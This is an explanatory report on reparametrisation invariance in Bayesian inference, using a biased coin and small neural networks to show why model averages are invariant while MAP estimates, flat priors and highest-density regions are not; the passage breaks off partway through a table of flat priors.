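# Reparametrisation invariance, prior choice and Bayesian model averaging

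## What is a parametrisation, and what should not depend on it?

A statistical method is reparametrisation invariant when its answer depends on the models under study and the data, but not on the numbers used to label the models. The issue of invariance first arose in disputes over how to represent ignorance about an unknown quantity, and it arises again with neural networks, whose labels are long lists of weights that nobody chose for their meaning. It matters for prior choice because a Bayesian has to spread probability over the candidate models before seeing any data, and a spread that is even under one labelling can be uneven under another. It also matters for Bayesian model averaging, which predicts with all the candidate models at once, weighting each by its probability given the data. These predictions are the same under every labelling, provided the statistician converts the prior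 correctly from one labelling to another.

### One coin, three labels

A parametrisation labels each member of a family of models with numbers. For a coin that may be biased, the family contains one model for each possible chance of heads. The obvious label is that chance, $p$, which lies between 0 and 1. Gamblers use the odds, $o = p/(1-p)$, which run from 0 to infinity. Statisticians often prefer the log-odds, $\lambda = \log(p/(1-p))$, which run over all the real numbers. A coin with $p = 0.75$ has odds of 3 and log-odds of about 1.10, and a coin with $p = 0.25$ has log-odds of about −1.10.

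Each of these numbers is a parameter, and any one of them determines the other two. Going from one to another is a reparametrisation, a one-to-one change of labels for the same family that changes nothing about the coin.

To learn about the coin from tosses, a Bayesian needs two ingredients. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given member of the family: for $x$ heads and $y$ tails in a particular order it is $p^x(1-p)^y$. The prior is a probability distribution over the members before the data arrive. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution after the data. In the form that Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, use, the posterior is proportional to prior times likelihood:

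$$\pi(p \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \pi(p)\; p^x (1-p)^y .$$

The proportionality sign omits a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. In a tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, Bob Carpenter simulated ten tosses of a coin whose true chance of heads was 0.3 and got four heads. With a flat prior on $p$, the posterior is proportional to $p^4(1-p)^6$, and its mean is 5/12, or about 0.417.

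### Density and measure

Yan and colleagues point out that the symbol $\pi$ in Bayes' theorem can stand for two different things. If the parameter takes separate values, $\pi$ is a probability mass, which gives the probability of each value. If the parameter is continuous, $\pi$ is a density, a probability *per unit of the parameter*, which must be multiplied by a small width to give a probability. A density therefore depends on the unit, and a reparametrisation changes the unit, usually by different amounts at different parameter values.

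A measure does not depend on the parametrisation, because it assigns probability to sets of models. For example, the coins with $p$ between 0.50 and 0.55 are the same set as the coins with log-odds between 0 and about 0.20. Stan's *Reparameterization and Change of Variables*, a chapter of the language's documentation, treats the posterior as a measure, so only the density that a programmer writes depends on the parametrisation.

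Suppose the prior is flat in $p$. Coins with $p$ between 0.50 and 0.55 get probability 0.05, and so do coins with $p$ between 0.90 and 0.95. On the log-odds scale, the first interval has width 0.20 and the second has width 0.75. The same probability is spread over nearly four times the width in the second interval, so the average density there is nearly four times lower.

The general rule follows from the same bookkeeping. Let $\theta$ be the old parameter with density $\pi$, let $\phi = g(\theta)$ be the new one with density $q$, and suppose for now that $g$ is increasing. The event that $\phi$ is at most $c$ is the event that $\theta$ is at most $g^{-1}(c)$, so the two have equal probability:

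$$\int_{-\infty}^{c} q(\phi)\, d\phi \;=\; \int_{-\infty}^{g^{-1}(c)} \pi(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ gives the change-of-variables rule,

$$q(\phi) \;=\; \pi\big(g^{-1}(\phi)\big)\,\left|\frac{d\,g^{-1}(\phi)}{d\phi}\right| ,$$

where the absolute value takes care of decreasing relabellings. The last term is the Jacobian factor. With several parameters it becomes the absolute value of a determinant, that of the matrix of partial derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones, and it measures how much the relabelling stretches or squeezes a small volume.

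Log-odds $\lambda$ convert to a probability by $p = 1/(1+e^{-\lambda})$, whose derivative is $p(1-p)$. A prior flat in $p$ has density 1, so its density in log-odds is $p(1-p)$. This is the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a peak of 1/4 at $\lambda = 0$. Odds $o$ convert to a probability by $p = o/(1+o)$, whose derivative is $(1-p)^2$, so the same prior has density $(1-p)^2$ in odds, which is highest at odds of zero and falls from there.

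| Chance $p$ | Odds | Log-odds | Density per unit of $p$ | Density per unit of odds | Density per unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | −2.20 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Every column describes the same prior, but someone who saw only the last column might conclude that it favours fair coins, and someone who saw only the odds column might conclude that it favours coins that hardly ever land heads.

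Statisticians once treated a flat prior as the neutral choice for anyone who knew nothing about a parameter, but by the change-of-variables rule, a prior that is flat in one parameter is generally not flat in another. Fisher (1922), in *Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the coin by an angle $\theta$ with $\sin\theta = 2p - 1$ and asked whether ignorance should now mean a flat prior in $\theta$. If so, the posterior in terms of $p$ is proportional to $p^{x-1/2}(1-p)^{y-1/2}$, whereas the flat prior in $p$ gives $p^x(1-p)^y$. For Carpenter's four heads in ten, the posterior mean moves from 0.417 to 0.409. This small change comes only from the choice of parameter, since the data and the professed ignorance are the same.

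The objection predates Fisher. Zabell (2022), in *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference*, traces it to the German physiologist Johannes von Kries, who noticed that a flat prior on a substance's specific weight is not flat on its specific volume. Zabell also records that Fisher did not object to Thomas Bayes's own flat prior, which described a physical mechanism. Bayes had imagined a point landing at random on a table, with its position setting the chance of success. Fisher objected to using a flat prior to represent ignorance. Whether another rule, such as the Jeffreys prior, can represent ignorance is a separate question.

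### What it takes for a method to be invariant

A statistical method takes in data and a family of models, and often also something expressed in the parameter, such as a prior density or a starting guess. We can translate these inputs into new parameters, run the method there, and translate the answer back. The method is reparametrisation invariant if this gives the same answer as running it in the old parameters, for every smooth one-to-one relabelling. The answer can be an estimate, a probability, or a whole path. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, applies the test to a training procedure by asking whether it passes through the same sequence of distributions in both parametrisations.

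*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gives two rules for changing parametrisation. An ordinary function of the models keeps its values, so a coin's likelihood is the same number however the coin is labelled. A density is multiplied by the Jacobian factor.

Maximum likelihood, which picks the model with the highest likelihood, gives the same answer in either parametrisation. For four heads in ten it gives $p = 0.4$, or log-odds of −0.405, which describe the same coin. The MAP estimate, the parameter value at which the posterior density is highest, depends on the parametrisation. In terms of $p$, the posterior density $p^4(1-p)^6$ peaks at 0.40. In log-odds, the Jacobian factor makes it $p^5(1-p)^7$, which peaks at $p = 5/12$, about 0.417. Fisher had already observed that such a peak "can be brought to have any value, by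 an appropriate change of scale". The posterior mean of $p$ is 0.42 in both of Carpenter's runs, and the posterior probability of any given set of coins is also the same in both.

Carpenter also ran the calculation with the log-odds as the parameter, keeping the line that declared $p$ uniform but deliberately leaving out the Jacobian factor. The posterior mean came out at 0.40. Without the factor, the prior was flat in log-odds, which is a different measure over coins that puts more weight near $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. People can also mistake relabelling errors for paradoxes. A 2024 preprint by Mosegaard and Curtis claimed that Bayesian methods are mathematically inconsistent. Yan and colleagues wrote their note in reply, and found that two of the preprint's examples contained the same error, an incorrect relabelling of the data.

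Whether a method is invariant depends on what counts as an input. A method that specifies a particular prior can be invariant, because the prior is transformed to the new parameters with its Jacobian factor. The instruction "use a flat prior" is not invariant, because it is applied afresh in each parametrisation and generally gives a different prior. Kristiadi and colleagues extend this point. They argue that many failures of invariance, including the MAP estimate's, come from failing to transform an unstated choice of how to measure distance and volume among the parameters, and that transforming this choice along with everything else restores invariance. Their argument seems mathematically right, but the question then becomes who made the choice and on what grounds.

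Reparametrisation invariance concerns only pairs of parametrisations connected by a smooth one-to-one map. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) distinguishes it from "parametrisation independence", a stricter requirement that applies to any two parametrisations of a model, including pairs with no such map between them. No non-trivial method of the kind that paper studies can meet the stricter requirement. This report uses invariance from here on.

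These failures still turn up in new methods. Large Language Bayes (Domke, 2025) takes a problem described in plain words, has a language model write many candidate statistical programs for it, and averages their answers. In theory, each program's weight is proportional to its marginal likelihood, the probability the program gives to the data, averaged over its prior. The marginal likelihood is invariant under reparametrisation, but in practice the method replaces it with a lower bound. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) showed that this bound is not invariant.

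Xu's test case was a textbook problem about effects in eight schools. One program draws each school's effect from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread $\tau$. The other draws a standard normal number, multiplies it by $\tau$ and adds $\mu$. The two programs define the same model, which Xu confirmed point by point to within rounding error. Yet when the bound used a simple Gaussian approximation, one program got 6.1 times the weight of the other. With the better approximation that the published method uses, the ratio was 1.9, and it was 8.9 in a synthetic problem with 64 groups. The weights differ because a distribution that is Gaussian in one program's parameters is generally not Gaussian in the other's, so the bound is looser for one program than for the other. Which form a program uses depends largely on the language model that wrote it. Across six language models, the share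 of programs in the first form ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Relabelling is not weight symmetry

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (also counted as weights here), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number. A common choice is the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Choosing values for all the weights fixes the function the network computes.

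Training is a search for weights that make a loss small. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Several standard losses are the negative logarithm of a likelihood, so minimising them is maximum likelihood estimation. A network design is thus a family of models, like the coin's, and the weights are its parameters.

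The coin has one advantage over the network. Two different values of $p$ are always two different coins, whereas two different weight settings can be one and the same function. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, give about the smallest possible case, a network with two weights:

$$f(x) = w_1\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x).$$

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a$. So

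$$\frac{w_1}{a}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a\, w_2 x) = \frac{w_1}{a}\, a\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x) = w_1\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x),$$

and the settings $(w_1, w_2)$ and $(w_1/a,\, a w_2)$ compute the same function for every positive $a$. The pairs (2, 3), (1, 6) and (0.2, 30) all give $6x$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise.

Roy and colleagues, among others, call this move a reparametrisation, but it differs from the change from $p$ to log-odds, and Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish the two. A change of labels involves two parameter spaces, each with its own formula. A symmetry involves one space and one formula, which gives the same result at several points in the space. In the toy network, recording the second weight in tenths, as $v_2 = 10 w_2$, is a change of labels. The setting (2, 3) becomes (2, 30), and the formula has to become $w_1 \mathrm{ReLU}(v_2 x / 10)$ to compensate. Going from (2, 3)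 to (0.2, 30) is a symmetry, because the network computes the same function with the original formula. From here on, "reparametrisation" always means a change of labels, and "weight symmetry" means that different weight settings, in the same labelling, compute the same function.

Like scaling, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. This works for any activation function, as long as every neuron in the layer uses the same one. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also lists sign flips for tanh networks and, for linear networks, multiplying one layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the next layer's by its inverse.

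*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that positive scaling and exchange of neurons, separately or combined, account for every *quasianalytic* map of a ReLU network's whole weight space that preserves the network's function. Quasianalytic roughly means so smooth that the map's behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. A layer of ten neurons has ten free scaling factors and 3,628,800 possible orderings, none of which affect the function the network computes.

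Fisher encountered a simpler form of the same problem in 1922. Suppose two hypotheses X and Y start with equal prior probability, and after the data their probabilities are in the ratio $x$ to $y$. If someone then splits X into two versions by a distinction that has no bearing on the data, and again gives every hypothesis equal prior probability, the ratio of X to Y becomes $2x$ to $y$ without any new evidence. The distinctions between symmetric weight settings are irrelevant in the same way, and they come from the network's design. Any rule that spreads probability evenly over settings therefore gives a larger share to the functions that have more of them.

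## Why does averaging predictions give the same answer under every parametrisation?

Reparametrising a family of models changes the posterior density, but it also changes the widths of the parameter intervals that the models occupy. The two changes cancel exactly in a Bayesian model average, which follows from the change-of-variables rule and one substitution in an integral.

### The Jacobian factors cancel

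Let $\theta$ label the models, with prior density $\pi(\theta)$ and likelihood $L(\theta)$. Let $h(\theta)$ be a prediction, meaning any number that a model determines, such as a coin's chance of heads on the next toss or a network's output for a particular photograph. The Bayesian model average is

$$A \;=\; \frac{\int h(\theta)\, L(\theta)\, \pi(\theta)\, d\theta}{\int L(\theta)\, \pi(\theta)\, d\theta} .$$

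Now relabel the models by $\phi = g(\theta)$, where $g$ is smooth and one-to-one with a smooth inverse. The prediction and the likelihood keep their values, because they belong to the model. The prior density picks up its Jacobian factor, so the numerator in the new parameter is

$$\int h\big(g^{-1}(\phi)\big)\, L\big(g^{-1}(\phi)\big)\, \pi\big(g^{-1}(\phi)\big) \left|\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right| d\phi .$$

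To evaluate this integral, substitute $\phi = g(\theta)$. The substitution turns each small width $d\phi$ into $|d\phi/d\theta|\, d\theta$, which gives

$$\int h(\theta)\, L(\theta)\, \pi(\theta) \left|\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right| \left|\frac{d\phi}{d\theta}\right| d\theta \;=\; \int h(\theta)\, L(\theta)\, \pi(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

The two derivatives are reciprocals, so their product is 1 at every $\theta$ and the numerator does not change. With several parameters, the derivatives become the determinants of two inverse matrices, and their product is again 1. Setting $h = 1$ shows that the denominator does not change either, so $A$ stays the same.

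For the coin, an interval of width 0.01 in $p$ near $p = 0.75$ has width 0.053 in log-odds and 0.16 in odds. Multiplying these widths by their Jacobian factors, 0.1875 for log-odds and 0.0625 for odds, gives 0.01 in both cases, so the factors cancel the change in width.

The proof assumes that the prediction and the likelihood depend on the model and not on its label, and that the prior in the new labelling is the old prior transformed with the Jacobian factor. It does not require a flat prior, a prediction that is a simple function of the parameter, or a lot of data.

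For neural networks the result is more than thirty years old. Wolpert, in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, a paper of 1993, considered the average function that a Bayesian would predict with after seeing a training set $t$. It can be computed by integrating over functions $f$ or over weights $w$:

$$E(f \mid t) \;=\; \int f\, p(f \mid t)\, df \;=\; \int \mathrm{net}(w)\, p(w \mid t)\, dw ,$$

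where $\mathrm{net}(w)$ is the function that the network computes with weights $w$. Wolpert's loose explanation is the cancellation above. His formal derivation goes further than one-to-one relabellings, since it also covers networks with more weights than it takes to specify the function. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, state the same identity for modern networks: the average is the same whether one takes it over the posterior on parameters or over the posterior on functions.

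### The same average without densities

Wolpert also noted that measuring devices and computers have finite accuracy. Strictly, then, a network has finitely many possible inputs and outputs, and the functions from one to the other form a finite list. Each function $f$ on the list has a prior probability $P(f)$ and not a density. To find it, add up the prior probability of all the weight settings that compute $f$. In the two-weight network $w_1 \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, the settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) both contribute to the function that equals $6x$ for positive $x$. The likelihood $L(f)$ depends only on the function, so the average prediction for an input $x$ is

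$$\bar f(x) \;=\; \frac{\sum_f f(x)\, P(f)\, L(f)}{\sum_f P(f)\, L(f)} .$$

No label appears anywhere in this formula, and so there is nothing for a Jacobian factor to correct.

Suppose only three coins are possible, with chances of heads 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and each has prior probability 1/3. After three heads and one tail, their likelihoods are 3/256, 16/256 and 27/256, so their posterior probabilities are 3/46, 16/46 and 27/46. The predicted chance of heads is 29/46, or 0.630. Labelling the coins by their odds of heads (1/3, 1 and 3) changes none of these numbers, and the coin with $p = 0.75$ is still the most probable. The MAP estimate depends on the parametrisation only when the models form a continuum, because it then maximises a probability density.

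Even in a finite list, splitting one entry into two can change which entry is most probable without changing the average prediction. If we split the 0.75 coin into two versions, minted in different years, and divide its prior probability equally between them, each version has posterior probability 13.5/46, so the fair coin, at 16/46, becomes the most probable entry. The average is still 0.630, because the two versions make the same prediction and their probabilities add up to the original coin's. Splitting is not a relabelling, since it turns one entry into two, but it resembles weight symmetry, where different weights give the same predictions.

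### Three heads and a tail under three labellings

We return to the full range of coins, with a prior uniform in $p$ and the same three heads and one tail. The posterior density in $p$ is $20\,p^3(1-p)$, a Beta(4, 2) distribution. (A Beta($a$, $b$) density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and has mean $a/(a+b)$.) Multiplying it by the Jacobian factors from the three-label coin gives the density in log-odds, with factor $p(1-p)$, and in odds, with factor $(1-p)^2$. Each entry below the first row is a chance of heads, converted back to $p$ where necessary.

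| | Working in $p$ | Working in log-odds | Working in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior density, up to a constant | $p^3(1-p)$ | $p^4(1-p)^2$ | $p^3(1-p)^3$ |
| Average prediction for the next toss | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Posterior median | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| MAP estimate | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Posterior mean of the parameter | 0.667 | 0.697 | 0.8 |

The MAP row comes from finding where each density peaks, and the last row comes from averaging the parameter. The mean log-odds is 5/6, which corresponds to $p = 0.697$, and the mean odds is 4, which corresponds to $p = 0.8$. With the same prior and the same four tosses, an analyst who reported the MAP estimate in odds would call the coin fair, while one who reported the mean odds would say it lands heads four times in five.

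Two entries in the last two rows equal the average prediction of 0.667, but neither match holds for models in general. The posterior mean of $p$ matches because the prediction here is $p$ itself. The MAP estimate in log-odds matches because a Beta($a$, $b$) posterior, written in log-odds, is proportional to $p^a(1-p)^b$, which peaks at $p = a/(a+b)$, and this is also the mean of $p$.

Both matches fail for a different prediction. The average chance that the next two tosses are both heads is the posterior mean of $p^2$, which is 20/42, or 0.476, under every labelling. A coin with $p = 0.667$ would give 0.444. No single coin reproduces all the averaged predictions. One with $p = 0.690$ matches the average for two heads but gives two tails a chance of 0.096, where the average gives 0.143. The average allows for the possibility that the coin is more or less biased than it looks, which makes two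 tosses more likely to agree than they would be with $p$ fixed at 0.667.

Relabelling the parameter can move the MAP estimate almost anywhere. Qiu and colleagues show this with $\phi = (\theta - \theta_0)^3$, whose slope is zero at a chosen value $\theta_0$, so the density in $\phi$ is infinite there (as long as the original density is not zero). With $\theta_0 = 0.2$, the most probable coin after three heads and a tail is one that lands heads a fifth of the time. The inverse of this relabelling is not smooth where $\theta = 0.2$. Adding a small multiple of $\theta$ to the cube fixes this and makes the peak finite, and a small enough multiple puts the peak as close to 0.2 as we like. The average prediction is 0.667 in every case, because wherever relabelling raises the density, it shrinks the width by the same factor.

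### Three meanings of "weight-space average"

People who say that they average "in weight space" can mean any of three procedures, and only one of them is invariant.

Averaging predictions over the weights gives the Bayesian model average, provided the prior is transformed along with the parametrisation. All three premises of the proof then hold. The weights are only the variable of integration, so the result is the same as in function space.

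Averaging the weights means taking the mean of the parameter and predicting with the one model that has this mean as its label. This breaks the premise that the averaged quantity depends only on the model, because a weight is part of a label. For the coin, the prediction is 0.667, 0.697 or 0.8, depending on the parametrisation. Only relabellings that stretch and shift the parameter uniformly, such as writing $p$ as a percentage, leave the prediction unchanged.

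Qiu and colleagues have a regression example in which a weight $\theta$ sets the height of a bump in a curve through $e^\theta$, and the prior on $\theta$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. Before any data arrive, the mean weight is 0, which gives a bump of height 1. The mean height is $e^{0.72}$, about 2.05. They add that plentiful data do not generally remove this kind of gap. Even when the posterior is Gaussian in both spaces, so that the MAP weights are also the mean weights, the function at the mean weights is generally not the mean function, because the function is not linear in the weights. (Averaging the weights of trained networks meets a further obstacle in weight symmetry.)

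An analyst who declares the prior flat afresh in each labelling averages the right quantity with the wrong weights, because invariance requires the prior to be the same measure in both labellings. After three heads and a tail, a prior flat in log-odds gives the next head a probability of 0.75, while a prior flat in $p$ gives 0.667. The slip is easy to make because the formula for the average looks the same in both cases. Stan's documentation, citing the statistician Andrew Gelman, takes a more relaxed view. People habitually use certain natural classes of priors, so a new parameter tends to bring a new prior with it, which changes the model, often usefully. That seems fair as modelling advice, but the analyst has then chosen a different model and should expect a different prediction.

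Wolpert examined whether the prior can absorb the Jacobian factor that generally makes the most probable weights and the most probable function differ. It can, because the factor does not depend on the data, but the change also alters the average prediction. The coin can illustrate this, with the log-odds as the weight and $p$ as the function. The most probable log-odds corresponds to $p = 0.667$, while the most probable $p$ is 0.75. Multiplying the prior by $p(1-p)$ and rescaling it makes the posterior density in $p$ proportional to $p^4(1-p)^2$, which peaks at 0.667. Maximising the original posterior density over log-odds therefore gives the most probable $p$ under the new prior. But the new posterior is a Beta(5, 3), so the average prediction drops from 0.667 to 0.625.

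Wolpert concluded that one can keep the training objective or the average, but not both. The average depends on how much probability the prior assigns to each set of models. Adjusting the prior just to move a peak to a convenient place still shifts probability from some models to others, and so changes the average.

### The marginal likelihood

The denominator of $A$ is the marginal likelihood, so the proof also shows why the marginal likelihood is invariant. For the coin it is $\int p^3(1-p)\,dp = 1/20$ in every labelling. Statisticians compare families of models using ratios of marginal likelihoods, called Bayes factors, and use the marginal likelihoods as weights when they average across families. These averages are therefore also invariant, even if someone relabels only one family.

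Relabelling the *data* is slightly different. If a laboratory records the logarithm of a length instead of the length, each model's density for the observation gains a Jacobian factor. That factor depends on the observation and not on the model, so it multiplies every marginal likelihood by the same number and cancels from every Bayes factor and every posterior. One of the two incorrect data relabellings that Yan and colleagues found was in an example about Bayes factors.

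The exact integral is invariant, but approximations to it often are not. The Laplace approximation replaces the function under the integral with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. For the coin, whose exact marginal likelihood is 0.050, it gives 0.057 in $p$, 0.048 in log-odds and 0.032 in odds. For models whose parameters are probabilities, MacKay (1998), in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, found that the "softmax" parametrisation, which for two outcomes amounts to the log-odds, can improve on using the probabilities directly. It does so for the coin, where the approximation is 5% too low in log-odds and 14% too high in $p$.

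How much such errors matter depends on the models being compared. For the eight-schools problem, Xu computed the exact log marginal likelihood by numerical integration and got −31.311. A lower bound computed from 2,000 random draws came to −31.326 for the program that builds each school's effect from a standard normal number, and to −32.116 for the equivalent program that draws the effect directly. Xu then scored nine simpler models whose marginal likelihoods have exact formulas. Eight of them scored below −31.311 but above −32.116, so a comparison that used the second program's bound would have wrongly ranked the eight-schools model below all eight.

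Always rewriting programs in the form that gave the tighter bound here would not solve the problem, because the direct form had the tighter bound for some other models, including hierarchical models of counts and of yes-or-no outcomes. Xu's method generates alternative forms of each program, checks numerically that the Jacobian factor is right, and keeps the highest bound. This raised the bound for the program written in the worse form to −31.326. The method restores invariance only among the forms that the generator can reach.

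Some procedures combine a step that is invariant under reparametrisation with one that is not. Wolpert's example is the evidence procedure. It first integrates over all the weights to choose a setting of the prior, such as how strongly the prior favours small weights. It then predicts with the single most probable weight vector under that setting. Moving the Jacobian factor into the prior cannot fix the second step, because it changes the integral in the first.

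### Quantile intervals and highest-density regions

There are two common ways to build an interval that shows uncertainty about a coin. A quantile interval cuts off equal posterior probability at each end. A highest-density region contains the parameter values whose posterior density exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the region holds, say, 95% of the probability.

With one parameter, quantiles translate directly from one parametrisation to another. If 10% of the posterior probability lies on coins with $p$ below 0.24, then 10% lies on coins with log-odds below −1.15, since these are the same coins. In Carpenter's Stan tutorial, the 10%, 50% and 90% points for four heads in ten tosses were −1.15, −0.35 and 0.39 in log-odds, which translate to 0.24, 0.41 and 0.60, the same points he found working in $p$. (A relabelling that reverses the order swaps the 10% and 90% points but leaves the interval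 between them unchanged.) The posterior mean of $p$, which is a prediction, was also the same across his runs. The mean log-odds translates back to 0.409, whereas the mean of $p$ is 0.417.

Highest-density regions, like MAP estimates, can change substantially with the parametrisation, as Druilhet and Marin (2007) show in *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators*. They start from a uniform prior on $p$, the probability of heads, then toss a coin once and see heads. The MAP estimate of $p$ is 1 when computed in $p$, 2/3 in log-odds and 1/3 in odds, so the last estimate favours tails even though the only toss landed heads. The 95% highest-density region runs from 0.224 to 1 when computed in $p$. Computed in log-odds and translated back to $p$, it runs from about 0.134 to 0.984, which excludes $p = 1$.

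Both regions contain 95% of the posterior probability, whichever parametrisation is used. Many other sets do too, and the highest-density region is the shortest of them. Because length depends on the parametrisation, the choice of region does too.

Druilhet and Marin therefore measure length by the Jeffreys measure, which is built from the Fisher information (how sharply data can distinguish neighbouring models). Under this measure, the single head gives an estimate of $p = 3/4$ in every parametrisation. *Inferences from prior-based loss functions* instead builds regions by ranking parameter values by their posterior density relative to their prior density.

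The Jacobian factor appears in both densities and cancels, leaving the likelihood. After one head, the 95% region therefore runs from 0.224 to 1 under every parametrisation.

The defect affects software checks as well as reported intervals. Simulation-based inference fits approximate posteriors to models that exist only as simulators, and researchers test an approximation by counting how often its 95% region contains the true parameter. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) points out that with highest-density regions the result depends on the parametrisation. In its example, the region for a parameter $\theta$ is [−1.95, 1.95], while the region for $e^\theta$ is [0.03, 5.23], which corresponds to about −3.5 to 1.65 in $\theta$. Reparametrising can therefore make any cautious approximation appear overconfident under this test.

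Quantile intervals also have drawbacks. After one head, the central 95% interval for $p$ runs from 0.158 to 0.987, so it excludes the coin that always lands heads, which fits the data best. With several parameters, there is no single way to order the models and cut off both ends. A quantile interval for a prediction still works for a network with millions of weights, because a prediction is one number and its posterior distribution is the same under every parametrisation.

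### Losses on predictions and losses on parameters

In decision theory, a point estimate is the value that minimises the expected loss. Vehtari (2021), in *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions*, recalls the standard results that squared error gives the posterior mean, absolute error gives the median, and a loss that counts only exact hits gives the mode.

If the loss depends on the chosen action and the true model, but not on the model's label, then the proof applies to each action's expected loss, with the loss as $h$. Relabelling therefore leaves every action's expected loss unchanged, so the best action stays the same. Squared error in a prediction is such a loss, but squared error in "the parameter" is a different loss in each labelling, which is why the last row of the coin table varies.

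Jermyn (2005), in *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds*, calls the criticism of MAP and posterior-mean estimates on these grounds well founded, but notes that the problem does not arise when the application dictates the loss. A bookmaker whose costs grew with the squared error in the odds ought to quote odds of 4 for the coin, whatever parameter the software used internally. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) makes the corresponding point that someone who moves from squared error in $\theta$ to squared error in $\phi$ is solving a different decision problem, not changing coordinates.

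When no application supplies a loss, one can compare the models directly. Christian Robert recommended such "intrinsic" losses in 1996, and José Bernardo later built one from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Inferences from prior-based loss functions* (2011) recounts. For two coins with chances of heads $p$ and $q$, the divergence from the first to the second is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \;=\; p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} ,$$

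the average penalty per toss, on a logarithmic score, for predicting with $q$ when the true chance is $p$. It is not symmetric, so there are two ways to use it. Choosing $q$ to minimise the posterior average of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ gives the posterior mean of $p$, which is 0.667 for the three heads and a tail. Choosing $q$ to minimise the average of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ gives the coin whose log-odds equal the posterior mean log-odds, which is 0.697.

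Both estimates are invariant because both losses compare the coins themselves, not the parameters used to label them. Averaging the log-odds also gave 0.697, so the same estimate can come from an arbitrary choice of parameter or from minimising an invariant loss. Vehtari shows that the direction of the divergence that gives 0.667 here yields the point estimate with the best predictions. For some common distributions, the opposite direction yields unbiased estimates of location and scale with the smallest possible variance. Bernardo's loss takes the smaller of the two divergences, and Vehtari describes it as a compromise between them.

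## If I know nothing, is there a prior that every parametrisation agrees on?

The change-of-variables rule converts a prior from one parametrisation to another, but it does not supply the prior. A statistician with no opinion about a coin's bias still has to choose a prior, and the old advice to spread probability evenly gives a different one in each parametrisation. Several schools have since proposed rules that each give the same prior in every parametrisation, but the priors differ from rule to rule.

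### The cube factory

The old advice is to follow what philosophers call the principle of indifference. Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* quotes John Maynard Keynes's version, which says roughly that if we know of no reason to expect one alternative rather than another, they are equally probable relative to what we know.

The principle of indifference gives the same probabilities however we label a finite list of alternatives, but for a continuous quantity the probabilities can depend on the parametrisation. In *Indifference*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989) imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. A flat prior on edge length gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's edge is under 1 cm. The same cubes have a face area under 1 cm², out of a maximum of 4 cm², so a flat prior on face area gives them a probability of 1/4. They also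 have a volume under 1 cm³, out of a maximum of 8 cm³, so a flat prior on volume gives them a probability of 1/8.

Shackel points out that the principle of indifference does not provide the measure of size it needs on a continuum. Each single possibility there typically has probability zero, so the principle can only assign equal probabilities to sets of equal size. If $\mu$ is the chosen measure of size and $X$ the whole range, a set $A$ gets probability $\mu(A)/\mu(X)$.

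One reply is that the question is badly posed until we know which quantity the factory spreads evenly. Van Fraassen answers that anyone with that information no longer needs the principle, which was meant to make up for missing information. This seems a fair criticism of the unqualified principle, though it doesn't rule out more refined versions.

Even without relabelling, predictions from a flat prior can depend on how many categories the observer records. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes an urn of black and non-black objects, with a flat prior on the proportion of black ones. Suppose the observer instead records three colours, black, white and other, and puts a flat prior on the three proportions. The implied prior on the proportion $\theta$ of black objects is then proportional to $1-\theta$. After three black objects and one non-black object,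 the next is black with probability 4/6 under the two-category description and 4/7 under the three-category one.

### Four tosses under four flat priors

The same thing happens with the coin that landed heads three times and tails once. The table lists four priors, each flat in a different parameter, as densities per unit of $p$, the chance of heads.

| Prior flat in | Density per unit of $p$ | Posterior density, up to a constant | Predicted chance of heads |
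|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $1$ | $p^3(1-p)$ | 0.667 |
| Log-odds | $1/[p(1-p)]$ | $p^2$ | 0.75 |
| Odds of heads | $1/(1-p)^2$ | $p^3/(1-p)$ | none |
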